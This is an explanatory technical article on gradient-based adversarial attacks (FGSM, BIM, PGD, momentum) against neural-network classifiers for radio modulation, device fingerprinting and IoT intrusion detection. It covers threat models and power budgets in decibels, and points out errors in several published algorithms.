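# Adversarial Samples against Neural Networks in Wireless and IoT Security: The Fast Gradient Sign, Basic Iterative and Saliency-Map Attacks

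## What do neural networks do in wireless security, and what is an adversarial sample?

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, a computer adjusts on labelled examples until the output mostly matches the labels. Engineers use neural networks in wireless networks and the Internet of Things (IoT) mainly as classifiers, which take a list of numbers and return one label from a fixed set. The IoT consists of everyday devices with a network connection, such as sensors, locks and thermostats. Three of these classification tasks bear on security: recognising the modulation of a radio signal, identifying the device that sent it, and detecting intrusions in network traffic. In each case, an attacker who can compute how the output depends on the input can often find a small change to the input that turns a right answer into a wrong one. This change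 is called a *perturbation*, and the changed input is an *adversarial sample*, or "adversarial example" in many papers.

### What the three classifiers take in, and what their errors cost

Modulation is the variation of a carrier wave's amplitude, frequency or phase to transmit data. The type of modulation helps identify the kind of transmitter, such as a broadcast station, a radar or a local data link. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, wanted to use this information for spectrum sharing, where a radio has to find out who else is using a band before it transmits there.

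O'Shea and colleagues' network worked on nearly raw measurements. A receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves a quarter of a cycle apart, which gives two numbers at each instant, the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) values. They cut the stream of I/Q samples into windows of 128 pairs, so each input was a 2-by-128 grid of numbers, and trained the network to choose among 11 modulations. It was right about 87.4% of the time across all noise levels. No classifier could have avoided some of the remaining errors. 8PSK uses eight phase positions and QPSK uses four of those, so a short stretch of 8PSK can look exactly like QPSK. Later datasets are larger. *RadioML 2018.01A*, which *Automatic Modulation Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes, holds 2.56 million signals of 1,024 I/Q samples each, in 24 modulations.

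A wrong modulation label can lead a radio to interfere with a user it should have avoided, or to leave a free channel idle. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a perturbation that makes a classifier label QPSK as 16-QAM, a scheme with sixteen positions. A receiver that chose its decoder by that label would recover garbled data.

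Radio fingerprinting uses the same kind of signal to tell devices apart. No two transmitters are quite alike, because mixers, oscillators and amplifiers all deviate slightly from their specifications. *ORACLE* (2018) explains one such flaw, I/Q imbalance, in which the two signal paths amplify by slightly different amounts or differ in phase by slightly more or less than 90 degrees. These flaws do not disrupt communication, but they change the waveform in ways that a network can learn to use to identify the device. *DeepRadioID* (2019) tested this with 500 WiFi devices and 500 aircraft, using 128 I/Q samples at a time for WiFi and 1,024 unprocessed ones for the aircraft beacons.

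A weakness of raw I/Q samples is that they also depend on the path between transmitter and receiver, which changes when objects nearby move. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives its networks spectrograms, which show how a signal's energy is spread across frequencies over time. These spectrograms are built to cancel the effect of the path. The devices in the study used LoRa, a low-power, long-range radio standard common in the IoT.

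The harm from a wrong label is easiest to see in fingerprinting. In the systems that *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) examines, an access point uses the label to decide whether to admit a device, so an error can let an unauthorised device join under an authorised device's name. An impostor may not need a sophisticated attack. The study's attacker replayed recorded signals, without computing any gradients, and succeeded 95.96% of the time against a network trained to tell four transmitters apart. The network had no output for an unknown device, but refusing low-confidence answers did not give enough protection. Adversarial samples are therefore one of several weaknesses in these classifiers.

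An intrusion detector takes in a table instead of a signal. *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things* (2018) describes how one widely used table, BoT-IoT, was made. Researchers in Canberra built a test network with a simulated weather station, fridge, thermostat, garage door and set of motion-activated lights, attacked it, and recorded every packet. The program Argus then grouped the packets into flows, a flow being the traffic between two addresses and ports under one protocol, and computed a row of numbers for each: packet and byte counts, duration, and packets per second in each direction. The researchers added columns that summarise a sliding window of 100 connections, such as the number of inbound connections per source address, but none of these numbers record the packets' content.

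Ibitoye, Shafiq and Matrawy (2019), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, trained detectors on a reduced version of this table, with about 3.6 million rows and the ten features its makers rated best. Each row has one of five labels: normal traffic, reconnaissance (scanning a network for weak points), data theft, denial of service (DoS, a flooding attack), or distributed denial of service (DDoS). Some errors do much more harm than others. Labelling theft as normal lets an intruder continue. Labelling normal traffic as an attack raises a false alarm, and may cut off an innocent device if the system blocks automatically. Labelling a DoS flood as DDoS hardly matters, since the operator still learns of the flood. Overall accuracy counts all these errors equally, and it barely reflects errors on normal traffic or theft, because only 107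 of the roughly 734,000 test rows are normal traffic and 14 are theft.

### The smallest change that flips the label

Write *x* for the input, *f(x)* for the label the classifier gives it, and *r* for the perturbation. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, define the adversarial perturbation as the solution of a constrained optimisation problem:

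minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f(x + r)* ≠ *f(x)* and *x + r* ∈ *X*

Here ‖*r*‖ is the size of the perturbation and *X* is the set of valid inputs. The definition comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which worked with images and treated an input as valid if every pixel stayed between 0 (black) and 1 (white). This condition is loose for a radio signal, because almost any pair of I and Q values within the receiver's range could occur. It is strict for a row of traffic features, where a packet count must be a non-negative whole number and the mean duration of a group of records cannot exceed the maximum.

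The formula omits the requirement that the *correct* label stay the same. A human viewer can judge this for images, and for radio the transmitter determines the label, so a QPSK signal with faint interference is still QPSK. The correct label is harder to determine for network traffic. If an attacker thins out a flood until the victim's server can handle it easily, and the detector then labels the flow as normal, the detector has arguably made no mistake.

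Nobody knows how to solve the problem exactly for a network of realistic size, and most attacks turn it round. They fix a maximum size for the perturbation, the *budget* ε, and look within it for the change that does the most harm:

maximise *L(x + r, y)* subject to ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε

where *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss. The fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method are quick ways to approximate this maximum, and the saliency-map attack concentrates on a few influential features instead.

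The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Classifiers usually produce a probability for each label, and the most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and 0.01 gives 4.6. During training, the computer calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker does nearly the same calculation, but holds the weights fixed and finds how the loss would change with each *input* value. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per input value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

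Three numbers are enough to show how this works. Let the input be (3, 4, 12) and the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0), so that the adversarial sample is (3.3, 3.6, 12). There are three usual ways to measure the perturbation's size:

- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.4.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0.4²), here 0.5.
- The L0 norm is the number of values changed, here 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)

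Suppose the gradient at this input is (2, −0.5, 0.1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives the approximate change in the loss: 2 × 0.3 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8. If the network initially gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss rises from 0.105 to about 0.905, and that probability falls to about 0.40. If there are only two labels, the network now chooses the wrong one. The perturbation (−0.3, 0.4, 0) is the same size in all three norms, but it lowers the loss and makes the correct label more probable. The estimate treats the loss as a straight line near the input, so it becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows.

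Each norm suits a different kind of data. An L∞ budget allows a small change to every value. L2 measures total energy, and Sadeghi and Larsson call it the natural choice for radio because it accounts for the power of the perturbation. L0 counts the values changed, so it suits tables in which an attacker controls only a few columns. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. For example, a change of 0.01 in each of 256 input values has an L∞ norm of 0.01, an L2 norm of 0.16 and an L0 norm of 256. Units also matter. A budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the range for a feature scaled from 0 to 1, but almost nothing for a raw packet count.

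### Why a perturbation is not jamming

Radio engineers compare powers in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio, so that −10 dB means a tenth and −20 dB a hundredth. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the random noise at the receiver. Sadeghi and Larsson added two ratios for attacks. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) divides the power of the perturbation by that of the signal, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) divides it by that of the noise. Multiplying PSR by SNR cancels the signal power and leaves PNR, and since logarithms turn products into sums:

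PNR (dB) = PSR (dB) + SNR (dB)

Suppose the signal is ten times as strong as the noise (SNR 10 dB) and a perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power (PSR −10 dB). The perturbation is then as strong as the noise, so its PNR is 0 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson treat anything at or below that level as more or less imperceptible. On a cleaner channel, with an SNR of 18 dB, the same perturbation has a PNR of 8 dB and is about six times as strong as the noise. So a good channel, which helps the classifier in ordinary use, also makes an attack of a given strength easier to notice. PSR is related to the L2 norm, because power is proportional to the norm squared. The perturbation in the three-number example has a PSR of about −28 dB.

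A conventional jammer transmits noise or interference strong enough to stop the receiver from decoding the data. A calculated perturbation can disrupt a classifier far more than a burst of noise with the same power. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a simple model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results.

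Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 256 inputs, each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can move each input up or down by 0.01. If every move has the same sign as its weight, each adds 0.001 to the score, for a total shift of 0.256. If the signs are random, most of the moves cancel, and the typical shift is only 0.016 (the square root of 256, times 0.001). Both perturbations have the same power, but the first has 16 times the effect. To match it with random noise, a jammer would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, and the noise would still shift the score in the wrong direction half the time. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of inputs.

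Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they come close enough, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Experiments support at least the practical side of this argument, since small calculated perturbations do far more damage than random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the digits, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations calculated for the network reduced its accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Radio classifiers behave similarly. Ma and colleagues found that their perturbations badly degraded device identification, while noise of the same power had hardly any effect.

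Jamming and adversarial perturbations also differ in their target. Jamming destroys the message, which both ends of the link soon notice, whereas a perturbation aimed at a classifier can leave the message intact and go unnoticed. Adesina and colleagues describe attacks that fool a signal classifier at one receiver while the intended receiver still decodes the data with little loss. Some attacks combine features of both. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, count it as an evasion attack when an adversary jams the moments in which an IoT transmitter checks whether the channel is free. This attack exploits a classifier, but it uses well-timed interference rather than a perturbation computed value by value.

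### What the attacker can do, knows and wants

A threat model states what an experiment assumes about the attacker, and robustness figures mean little without one. The vocabulary is now fairly standard. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations.

Adversarial samples are used in *evasion* attacks, which happen at prediction time, when the network is already trained and the attacker can alter only its input. *Poisoning* attacks corrupt the training data, and *exploratory* attacks are used to learn how a classifier behaves, often in preparation for one of the other two. Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Cognitive Self-Organizing Networks*, state the usual assumptions for evasion, which are that the attacker may know the trained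 model in full but cannot change it or its training data.

Attacks fall into three classes according to how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the complete model and can compute its gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and typically trains a *surrogate model* to stand in for the real one, hoping that perturbations made for the surrogate will also work on the real model. *Grey-box* covers everything in between, and papers define it differently. Ma and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the model but lacks the data from one who has the data but not the model. Adesina and colleagues classify an attacker who knows only the statistics of the radio channel, and not its exact state, as grey-box, because a full white-box attack over the air requires knowing how the channel will distort the perturbation.

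Two attacks described as "black-box" can rest on very different assumptions. Harbi, Medani and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems*, describe a black-box attacker as one who sends queries to the model and studies the replies. That is realistic for an online image service but much less so in radio. Sagduyu and colleagues point out that a radio attacker can neither query a transmitter's classifier nor choose its exact input, and can only transmit and watch how the transmitter behaves. Attacks also differ in how the perturbation reaches the classifier. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) separates attacks with direct access to the classifier's input from those that must travel over the air and through a real receiver, with its imperfections. White-box attacks with direct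 access are the worst case for the defender. They are useful for finding out how fragile a model is, but much less useful for judging how likely an attack is in the field.

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it gives a label the attacker chose in advance. An untargeted attack is enough for an attacker who just wants a 16-QAM signal misclassified, but one who wants a particular device's privileges has to be labelled as that device, which takes a targeted attack. Targeted attacks are harder, and Ma and colleagues found that they needed more power to reach the same success rate.

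### From images to radio

Gradient-based evasion began in computer security and became well known through image recognition. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted later, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. At the end of 2013 Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and reported that perturbations made for one image classifier often fooled another with a different design or different training data. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method. Other groups working on images then developed the basic iterative method and the saliency-map attack. The first radio and network studies came in 2018. Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a modulation classifier derived from the 2016 one, using both perturbations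 fitted to each signal and universal ones that work on most signals. Usama and colleagues ran all three gradient attacks with self-managing networks in mind, although they tested them on a classifier of malware files drawn as greyscale images. In 2019 *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* examined over-the-air delivery, Sagduyu and colleagues studied IoT transmitters that sense the spectrum, and Ibitoye and colleagues carried out what they believed to be the first test of adversarial samples on a deep-learning intrusion detector for the IoT. When Harbi and colleagues reviewed IoT security research from 2020 to 2024, the fast gradient sign method, the oldest and simplest of the three attacks, was still the one that researchers used most.

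## How do the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods build a perturbation?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the same amount, up or down. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and computes a fresh gradient before each one. Both approximate the perturbation *r*, within a budget ε, that maximizes the loss *L(x + r, y)*. They often produce different perturbations because the gradient is the slope of the loss at a single point, and the slope can flatten or reverse a short distance away.

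### FGSM takes one step

Write *g* for the gradient, with one entry for each of the *n* input values. Close to *x*, the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the perturbation:

*L(x + r, y)* ≈ *L(x, y)* + *g*₁*r*₁ + *g*₂*r*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*r*ₙ

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by maximising the right-hand side instead of the true loss. The term *L(x, y)* does not depend on the perturbation, so only the sum matters. An L∞ budget lets each *r*ᵢ take any value from −ε to +ε regardless of the others, which means the attacker can make each product as large as possible on its own. The best choice is +ε where the gradient entry is positive and −ε where it is negative:

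*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(*g*)

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative entry and 0 for zero. No other perturbation within the budget raises the straight-line estimate of the loss further, and the rise equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For the gradient (2, −0.5, 0.1) from the earlier example and ε = 0.4, FGSM gives the perturbation (0.4, −0.4, 0.4) and an estimated rise in the loss of 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04. The perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0) had the same L∞ norm but an estimated rise of only 0.8.

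The sizes of the gradient entries have no effect on the perturbation. The third entry is a twentieth of the first, yet both inputs move by 0.4. This helps the attacker because a network that is very confident in the correct label usually has a tiny gradient, and multiplying a gradient by any positive number leaves its signs unchanged. The method also takes little computation, since it needs only one backward pass through the network, the calculation that training performs for every example. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call it the "fast" method for this reason in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*.

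FGSM's straight-line approximation finds the true worst-case perturbation for logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability for one of two labels. This works because the loss always rises as the sum moves away from the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

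The perturbation in the earlier example, where a score was summed from 256 weighted inputs, was also an FGSM step. It shifted the score by 0.256, while random signs typically shift it by about 0.016. Suppose the score starts at 0.2 and the label changes when it falls below zero. FGSM lowers the score to −0.056 and changes the label. A random perturbation of the same size would have to shift the score by 12.5 times its typical amount to change the label, which practically never happens.

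Goodfellow and colleagues write the FGSM shift as ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The random shift is about ε*m*√*n*, so the FGSM shift is √*n* times as large, whatever the weights are. That is 16 times as large for a window of 128 I/Q pairs and about 45 times for one of 1,024.

### Aiming for a particular label

An attacker who wants a specific wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one:

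*x′* = *x* − ε · sign(∇*L(x, y*target*)*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient with respect to the input, computed as if the target were the correct label. With only two labels, the targeted form gives the same perturbation as the untargeted form. With 11 modulations, the two can differ considerably, because the untargeted form pushes the input away from the correct label regardless of which label replaces it.

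Untargeted attacks can produce errors of little use to an attacker. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that on ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand labels, such attacks led to uninteresting mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore aimed some attacks at the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. An untargeted attack on an intrusion detector can likewise make it confuse DoS with DDoS, a harmless error.

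Sadeghi and Larsson used targeted steps to build a better untargeted attack on radio signals. Their algorithm tries each modulation as the target and uses bisection to search for the shortest step that changes the label. It tests the middle of the interval of possible step lengths, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow the interval to about a thousandth of the maximum step length. The algorithm then keeps the target that needed the shortest step. Plain FGSM always takes the maximum step, even when one a tenth as long would change the label.

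### Measuring the step by its power

The L∞ budget, which limits the largest change to any input value, came from work on images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore any change smaller than the precision of its input, and images are often stored with 8 bits per pixel. A limit on the change to each pixel fits this argument well. There is no equivalent reason to limit each value of a radio signal separately. Power matters more in radio, so an L2 budget suits it better.

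With an L2 budget, the best step under the same straight-line approximation points along the gradient itself:

*r* = ε · *g* / ‖*g*‖₂

Dividing by ‖*g*‖₂, the length of the gradient, gives a step of length ε. The estimated loss rises by ε‖*g*‖₂, the most possible for a step of that length, because the sum of products is largest when the step is proportional to the gradient. For the gradient (2, −0.5, 0.1), whose length is 2.06, a step of length 0.5 is about (0.48, −0.12, 0.02), so most of the change now goes to the first input, which affects the loss most. This step raises the estimated loss by about 1.03.

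The FGSM perturbation (0.4, −0.4, 0.4) has a length of 0.69. An L2 step of that length would raise the loss by about 1.43, against 1.04 for FGSM, so an L2 step can achieve the same estimated effect with less power. The saving depends on how evenly the gradient spreads over the inputs. If all gradient entries have the same size, the two steps are identical. If the entries follow a bell curve, FGSM needs about 2 dB more power for the same estimated effect. If 16 of 256 entries carry nearly all of the gradient, it needs about 12 dB more.

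Papers use different names for the L2 step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) calls it the fast gradient method, as do Sadeghi and Larsson, while *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers* (2023) calls it FGSM. An "FGSM attack" in a wireless paper may therefore not use the sign function, and its ε may be the length of the whole perturbation rather than the change to each value.

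### Converting ε to decibels

A value of ε means nothing for a radio signal until the signal's own scale is known. The conversion takes one line. FGSM changes every I and Q value by ε, so the perturbation's mean square is ε², and

PSR (dB) = 10 log₁₀(ε² / mean square of the signal's I and Q values)

In a signal of unit power, I² + Q² averages 1, so each component has an average power of 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the PSR is 0.01² / 0.5 = 0.0002, or about −37 dB. A PSR of −20 dB on the same signal corresponds to ε = √0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.071.

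"Unit power" and "unit energy" are easy to confuse. Power is an average over samples and energy is a total. *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021) scales each window of 128 I/Q pairs to unit energy, so the mean square of the 256 values is only 1/256. The same ε then makes a perturbation that is 128 times, or 21 dB, stronger relative to the signal:

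| ε (change per I or Q value) | PSR, unit power | PSR, unit energy over 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −57.0 dB | −35.9 dB |
| 0.01 | −37.0 dB | −15.9 dB |
| 0.03 | −27.4 dB | −6.4 dB |
| 0.1 | −17.0 dB | +4.1 dB |

In the bottom row, the same nominal budget gives a faint perturbation under one convention and a perturbation stronger than the signal under the other. On a clean channel with an SNR of 18 dB, even a perturbation with ε = 0.01 under the unit-energy convention would be about 2 dB stronger than the noise.

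*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* uses a third convention, in which each transmitted *symbol* has unit energy. A symbol is one step of the modulation, and a receiver usually takes several samples of it. The paper starts from the desired power ratio and computes ε from that. If the signal is *R* dB stronger than the perturbation and each symbol spans *s* samples,

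ε = √(10^(−*R*/10) / 2*s*)

The 2 arises because an FGSM perturbation adds ±ε to both I and Q, so its magnitude is √2 · ε at every sample. Its four possible phases are the same as those of QPSK. With *R* = 10 dB, ε is 0.22 at one sample per symbol and 0.079 at eight.

I/Q signals can differ greatly in power, so a perturbation of a given norm may be faint against one signal and obvious against another. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) therefore recommends stating attack strength as a ratio of signal to perturbation instead of a fixed norm. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports ε but also plots the corresponding power ratio for FGSM, so readers can convert between the two. This ratio has the signal in the numerator, so it is the PSR with its sign reversed.

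In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) study transmitters that perturb their own signals to stop eavesdroppers from identifying them. They limit the total energy of the perturbation to *P*. Their L2 step has length √*P*, which meets the limit. Their sign step changes every value by √*P*. Each signal has 256 complex samples, or 512 real values, so the sign step as printed has 512 times the permitted energy (27 dB too much), although the paper says it meets the limit. Dividing the step by √512 would correct this. Unless the code does so, the sign attack uses far more power than the L2 attack at the same nominal *P*.

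Ratios in decibels can also compare different quantities. Ma and colleagues add their perturbations directly to the spectrogram that enters the network, so their PSR compares values at the classifier's input, and an attacker could not determine the necessary transmitter power from it. Decibels are of little use for traffic tables. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) instead states its budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as 1%, 5% and 10% of the scaled feature range.

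### BIM takes many steps

Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM as a straightforward extension of FGSM. It needs a step size α, smaller than ε, and a number of steps *T*:

1. Start at the clean input: *x*₀ = *x*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point *x*ₜ, using the correct label.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient sign: *z* = *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L(x*ₜ*, y)*).
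4. Clip each value of *z* to the range from *x* − ε to *x* + ε, and to the range of valid inputs. The result is *x*ₜ₊₁.
5. Return to line 2 until *T* steps are complete.

Clipping means replacing a value outside a range with the nearest end of the range. In Kurakin and colleagues' images, pixel values ran from 0 to 255. With ε = 16, a pixel that started at 250 could go down to 234 but only up to 255, because 266 is not a valid brightness. For radio signals, usually only the ε range matters. The range in line 4 always surrounds the *clean* input. If it surrounded the current point instead, the total change could keep growing past the budget.

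Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, the smallest change a pixel can show, and chose the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε as the number of steps. For ε = 16, that makes 20 steps. Sixteen would be enough to change a pixel by the full ε if its gradient sign never changed, and the other four allow for some reversals. They describe this choice as a rule of thumb that also limits computation, since each step requires another backward pass.

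Some versions of BIM stop early. *Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service* (2020), a study of IoT classifiers, ends its attack as soon as the network gives a wrong answer. This keeps the perturbation small, but it leaves the input just across the boundary between two labels, where a little noise or a slightly different network might restore the correct label.

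### Why the smaller steps help

FGSM goes wrong when the gradient at the clean input stops being a good guide before the step ends. Two input values are enough to show it. Call the changes to them *a* and *b*, and suppose the network's margin in favour of the correct label is

*m* = 0.3 − 0.4*a* − 0.2*b* + max(0, *b* − 0.2)

The label is correct while the margin *m* is positive, so the attacker wants to push *m* below zero. The last term is zero until *b* reaches 0.2 and then rises in a straight line. Many networks consist largely of units with this shape, called rectified linear units (ReLUs). The attack starts at (0, 0), where the margin is 0.3, with a budget of ε = 1.

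At the start, raising either value lowers the margin, so FGSM raises both by the full budget and lands on (1, 1), where the margin is 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.5. The attack has increased the network's confidence in the correct label. FGSM moved *b* in the right direction but far past the bend at 0.2, beyond which increasing *b* raises the margin.

BIM with α = 0.25 finds a way through:

| Step | Point (*a*, *b*) | Margin *m* | Next move in *b* |
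|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.3 | up |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.2 | down |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.1 | up |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0 | down |
| 4 | (1, 0) | −0.1 | |

The value *a* rises steadily, while *b* moves back and forth across the bend. At the fourth step, the margin becomes negative and the label changes. The best point within the budget is (1, 0.2), with a margin of −0.14, and smaller steps would bring BIM closer to it.

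FGSM would fail here with any budget. It always changes *a* and *b* by equal amounts, and along that diagonal the margin never falls below 0.18. The L2 step also fails, because it changes *a* twice as fast as *b*, which lowers the margin to 0.1 at the bend but no further. Both steps go in the wrong direction, so a bisection search over their length would find no adversarial sample.

Experiments with real networks show a similar pattern. Kurakin and colleagues tested Inception v3, an image classifier, on 50,000 photographs. Even the smallest FGSM budget halved its accuracy, but increasing the budget up to 32 brightness levels did hardly any further damage. BIM did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of Communication Signal Adversarial Examples by Selectively Preserving Low-Frequency Components*, observed an overshoot in a radio signal.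 They took a finished perturbation and restored its frequency components one by one, from the lowest up. In one case the label changed from right to wrong, then back to right as they added more of the perturbation.

In the worked example, FGSM ends with both values at the edge of the budget, whereas BIM ends at (1, 0), with *b* unchanged and half the energy. The conversion from ε to PSR is therefore exact for FGSM (apart from any clipping to valid values) but gives only an upper limit on the PSR for BIM. BIM may use less power than FGSM when the two are compared at equal ε, and a larger ε when they are compared at equal PSR.

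### Random starts and momentum

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same steps as BIM but usually starts at a random point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack for testing defences. "Descent" refers to the negative of the loss, so the attack still raises the loss. "Projected" means that after each step the method moves the point to the nearest one within the budget. For an L∞ budget, this is the same as clipping each value. For an L2 budget, if the perturbation is longer than ε, the method scales it down to length ε and keeps its direction.

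A random start helps when the clean input lies where the margin is flat. Suppose the margin is 0.3 − max(0, *a* − 0.5), again with ε = 1. At *a* = 0 the slope is zero, so FGSM and BIM leave the input unchanged. A random start between −1 and 1 has a one-in-four chance of landing above 0.5, and from there the steps lead to *a* = 1 and a margin of −0.2. With ten independent starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. Attackers and testers often run PGD several times for this reason and keep the best result.

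Mądry and colleagues used restarts to check whether a much better perturbation existed within the budget. For individual test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended in many different places, often far apart, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this, they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist the others too. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. Their evidence came from images of digits and small photographs, so applying the conjecture to radio signals or traffic tables requires an extra assumption.

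Dong and colleagues changed the direction of each step instead of the starting point. Their momentum method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total *v* of past gradients, beginning at zero:

*v*ₜ₊₁ = μ*v*ₜ + ∇*L(x*ₜ*, y)* / ‖∇*L(x*ₜ*, y)*‖₁

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + α · sign(*v*ₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. With μ = 0, nothing carries over and the method reduces to ordinary iterative FGSM. Each gradient is divided by ‖∇*L*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because gradients vary greatly in size between steps and a single large one could otherwise dominate the total. The step size is ε/*T*, so *T* steps cannot exceed the budget and no clipping to it is needed.

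In the two-value example, with −*m* as the loss and μ = 1, the total after one step is (0.67, 0.33). The second gradient, scaled in the same way, is (0.33, −0.67), bringing the total to (1.00, −0.33). The entry for *a* grows because its two gradients have the same sign, while those for *b* partly cancel. Momentum is meant to keep a longer attack from following every small change in one network's loss surface, so it does not improve the final margin in an example this small.

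This matters most when the attacker has to work on a surrogate model. Dong and colleagues argue that FGSM "underfits", because the straight-line approximation fails over a long step, and that BIM "overfits", because it exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that the real model does not share. They made perturbations for Inception v3 and then tried them on Inception v4, a related image classifier:

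| Attack | Success on Inception v3 (white-box) | Success on Inception v4 (transferred) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 22.8% |
| Momentum | 100% | 48.8% |

The attack that is stronger against a known model can be weaker against an unknown one. Adding momentum removed much of this trade-off, but more than half of the resulting perturbations still failed to transfer.

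### The same names for different algorithms

Wireless and IoT papers describe these methods inconsistently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the usual version, in which BIM starts at the clean signal and PGD adds uniform random noise before the first step. *Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service* instead states that PGD differs from BIM by using more iterations. Ibitoye and colleagues describe PGD as a variation of FGSM that "omits the random start feature", which is backwards, since ordinary FGSM has no random start and PGD usually does.

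Other departures are mostly harmless. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) describes a PGD attack that starts at zero, takes *Q* steps of size ε/*Q* and has no projection. The steps cannot add up to more than ε, so the perturbation stays within its budget. By the definition in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), this is iterative FGSM. The same paper notes that clipping becomes necessary once the start is random and the step size is free. In the version without projection, however, a value that moves the wrong way for one step can no longer reach the edge of its budget, because no spare steps remain.

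A more serious error is in the BIM formula printed by Usama and colleagues, which takes the gradient at the clean input *x* in every iteration instead of at the current point. All the steps then go in the same direction, so the procedure is just FGSM split into smaller steps. In the two-value example, it would move along the diagonal and never change the label.

Ma and colleagues describe PGD as having a random start, but their printed algorithm starts at the clean signal, computes every gradient there, and clips the result to within α, rather than ε, of the clean signal. Followed literally, it moves to (0.25, 0.25) in the example, and each later step overshoots that point and is clipped back to it. The algorithm can do no more than a single FGSM step of size α, however many iterations it runs.

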